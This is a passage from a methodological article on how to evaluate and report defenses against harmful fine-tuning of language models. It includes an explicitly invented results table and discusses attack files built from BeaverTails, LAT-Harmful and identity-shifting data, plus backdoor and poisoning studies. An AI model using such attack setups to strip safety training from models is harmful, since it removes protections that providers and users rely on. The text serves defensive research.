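Running fewer seeds also saves compute but makes the results less reliable. In one case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, changing only the seed moved a model's harmfulness from 0.73 to 0.82. Reviewers can help by weighing five runs of one model against single runs of five models, as the paper recommends.

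### Reading the grid

The first step in reading the results is to work out how large a difference chance could produce. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, near the upper end of what Entesari and Fazlyab usually found. The average of three runs then has a standard error of 4/√3 ≈ 2.3 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 3.3. A gap of less than 7 points could easily be due to chance, and with so few seeds even a 9-point gap doesn't completely rule it out. In a grid with 22 comparisons, one or two will probably look convincing by chance.

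This table shows harmful scores for three imaginary defenses, where lower is safer. **All the numbers are invented.** The benign task is Alpaca, and the defender's harmful set comes from BeaverTails.

| Fine-tuning file | No defense | Defense A | Defense B | Defense C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca only | 24 | 10 | 9 | 25 |
| 10 from BeaverTails | 31 | 10 | 11 | 25 |
| 100 from BeaverTails | 52 | 13 | 19 | 26 |
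| 300 from BeaverTails | 71 | 17 | 68 | 27 |
| 10 from LAT-Harmful | 58 | 51 | 14 | 26 |
| 100 from LAT-Harmful | 88 | 85 | 31 | 27 |
| 300 from LAT-Harmful | 93 | 91 | 90 | 29 |
| Identity-shifting | 74 | 70 | 33 | 73 |

**Defense A works only on its own dataset.** It keeps the score at 17 or below with BeaverTails but does almost nothing against LAT-Harmful. The LAT-Harmful attacks are stronger, but that doesn't explain the difference. Without a defense, 10 LAT-Harmful examples raise the score to 58, less than the 71 from 300 BeaverTails examples. With A, the LAT-Harmful attack still scores 51, while the BeaverTails attack scores 17.

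The results would support the claims that defense A resists fine-tuning on unseen BeaverTails examples, at mixing ratios up to 30% and with the training settings used, and that it limits the damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca. They wouldn't support a claim that it protects against harmful fine-tuning in general.

Defense B works against both sources with 10 or 100 harmful examples but fails with 300. These results support the claim that B greatly reduces the harm from up to 100 harmful examples in a file of 1,000. The limit lies somewhere between 100 and 300, but the grid doesn't show whether it depends on the number of harmful examples or their share of the file. B would suit a service that filters uploads, where it only has to deal with the harmful examples the filter misses. It would be of little use for open weights, because attackers can add as many harmful examples as they like.

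**Defense C fails on benign data.** C behaves like a good filter for explicit harm. Its score hardly changes as harmful examples are added, and the reduction from 93 to 29 is large. But its score never falls below 25, because Alpaca alone does that much damage and C does nothing to prevent it. The results support the claim that C removes most of the effect of explicitly harmful examples. If SST2 had been the only benign task, C might have scored close to 0 throughout, and this weakness would have gone unnoticed.

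B is much better than C for a customer with clean data but much worse against 300 harmful examples. Their averages over the eight files are close, at 34 for B and 32 for C. A reader who saw only the averages would miss this difference, which is a good reason to print the whole grid.

Real defenses rarely fit one pattern this neatly, and results might differ with another benign task. If defense A outperformed the no-defense baseline on Alpaca but not on GSM8K, for instance, anyone claiming that A helps would have to name the task.

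### Low scores that don't show protection

A model can have a low harmful score because it is broken. Dahlgren and Muhamed therefore multiply safety by capability at each checkpoint, so a model needs both to score well. They define safety as the share of WMDP's dangerous-biology questions that the model answers wrong. TAR averaged 0.917 for safety over the attacks and 0.144 for capability, which put it last of eleven models.

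TAR's safety score of 0.917 is suspiciously high. It means the model got only about 8% of the answers right, while random guessing would get about 25% right and score 0.75. The model was probably failing to give valid answers. In TamperBench, a model defended with TAR failed to name an option letter for 22% of MMLU-Pro questions even before an attack.

Poor learning of the customer's task is a milder version of the same problem. In Entesari and Fazlyab's GSM8K test on the smaller Qwen model, two defenses kept the harmful score near its level before fine-tuning. But with either defense, the model solved only about 14% of the math problems, compared with 17% before fine-tuning and 63% when fine-tuned without a defense. A provider could get much the same result at no cost by refusing to fine-tune.

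An attack can also be too strong to show differences between defenses. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, every defense in *INSEP* (2026) scored within 0.07 of the undefended model's 0.727. All of them fail against that attack, but the result is little help in predicting which would do best against a milder one.

### What a paper has to report

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from missing details, most of which would fit on one page of an appendix. *SoK* (2025), a review of defenses against backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model), found similar gaps in that field. Many backdoor papers did not report how well the attack works without a defense, and researchers often chose the share of poisoned data arbitrarily.

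A paper on harmful fine-tuning should give:

- **The starting model**, including any safety training the researchers added and its harmful score before fine-tuning.
- **The data**, including the exact version of each dataset, the source of the harmful answers, any system prompt, and how the researchers kept the defender's, attacker's and test questions apart.
- **The mixture**, as *n*, *p* and *k*, with the average answer length for the benign and harmful parts.
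- **The training run**, including passes, batch size, total updates, learning rate and its schedule, optimizer, LoRA settings, and how the code averages the loss.
- **The defense's settings**, the attack used to choose them, and the number of tuning runs for the new defense and for each older one.
- **The test**, including the prompts, the judge, the cutoff for calling an answer harmful, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.
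- **The results for every file**, with the undefended baseline beside them, the spread over seeds, task accuracy, and a measure of general ability.

The cutoff for counting an answer as harmful can move a score by several points. Entesari and Fazlyab count an answer as harmful if the classifier gives it a probability above 0.4, which gives the original Llama-3.1-8B a score of 55.3%. The median probability was 0.435, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the same answers would score below 50%.

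Temperature can also affect the results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, while Mistral models showed no clear difference. At 0.7, the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time, so scoring only one answer per prompt adds noise.

Publishing the code and the files would cover most of the list. SafeTuneBed and TamperBench both keep their settings in configuration files that others can rerun. The undefended results are also worth publishing in full, because the next group to test a defense on the same model and files could reuse them and run more seeds with the computing time saved.
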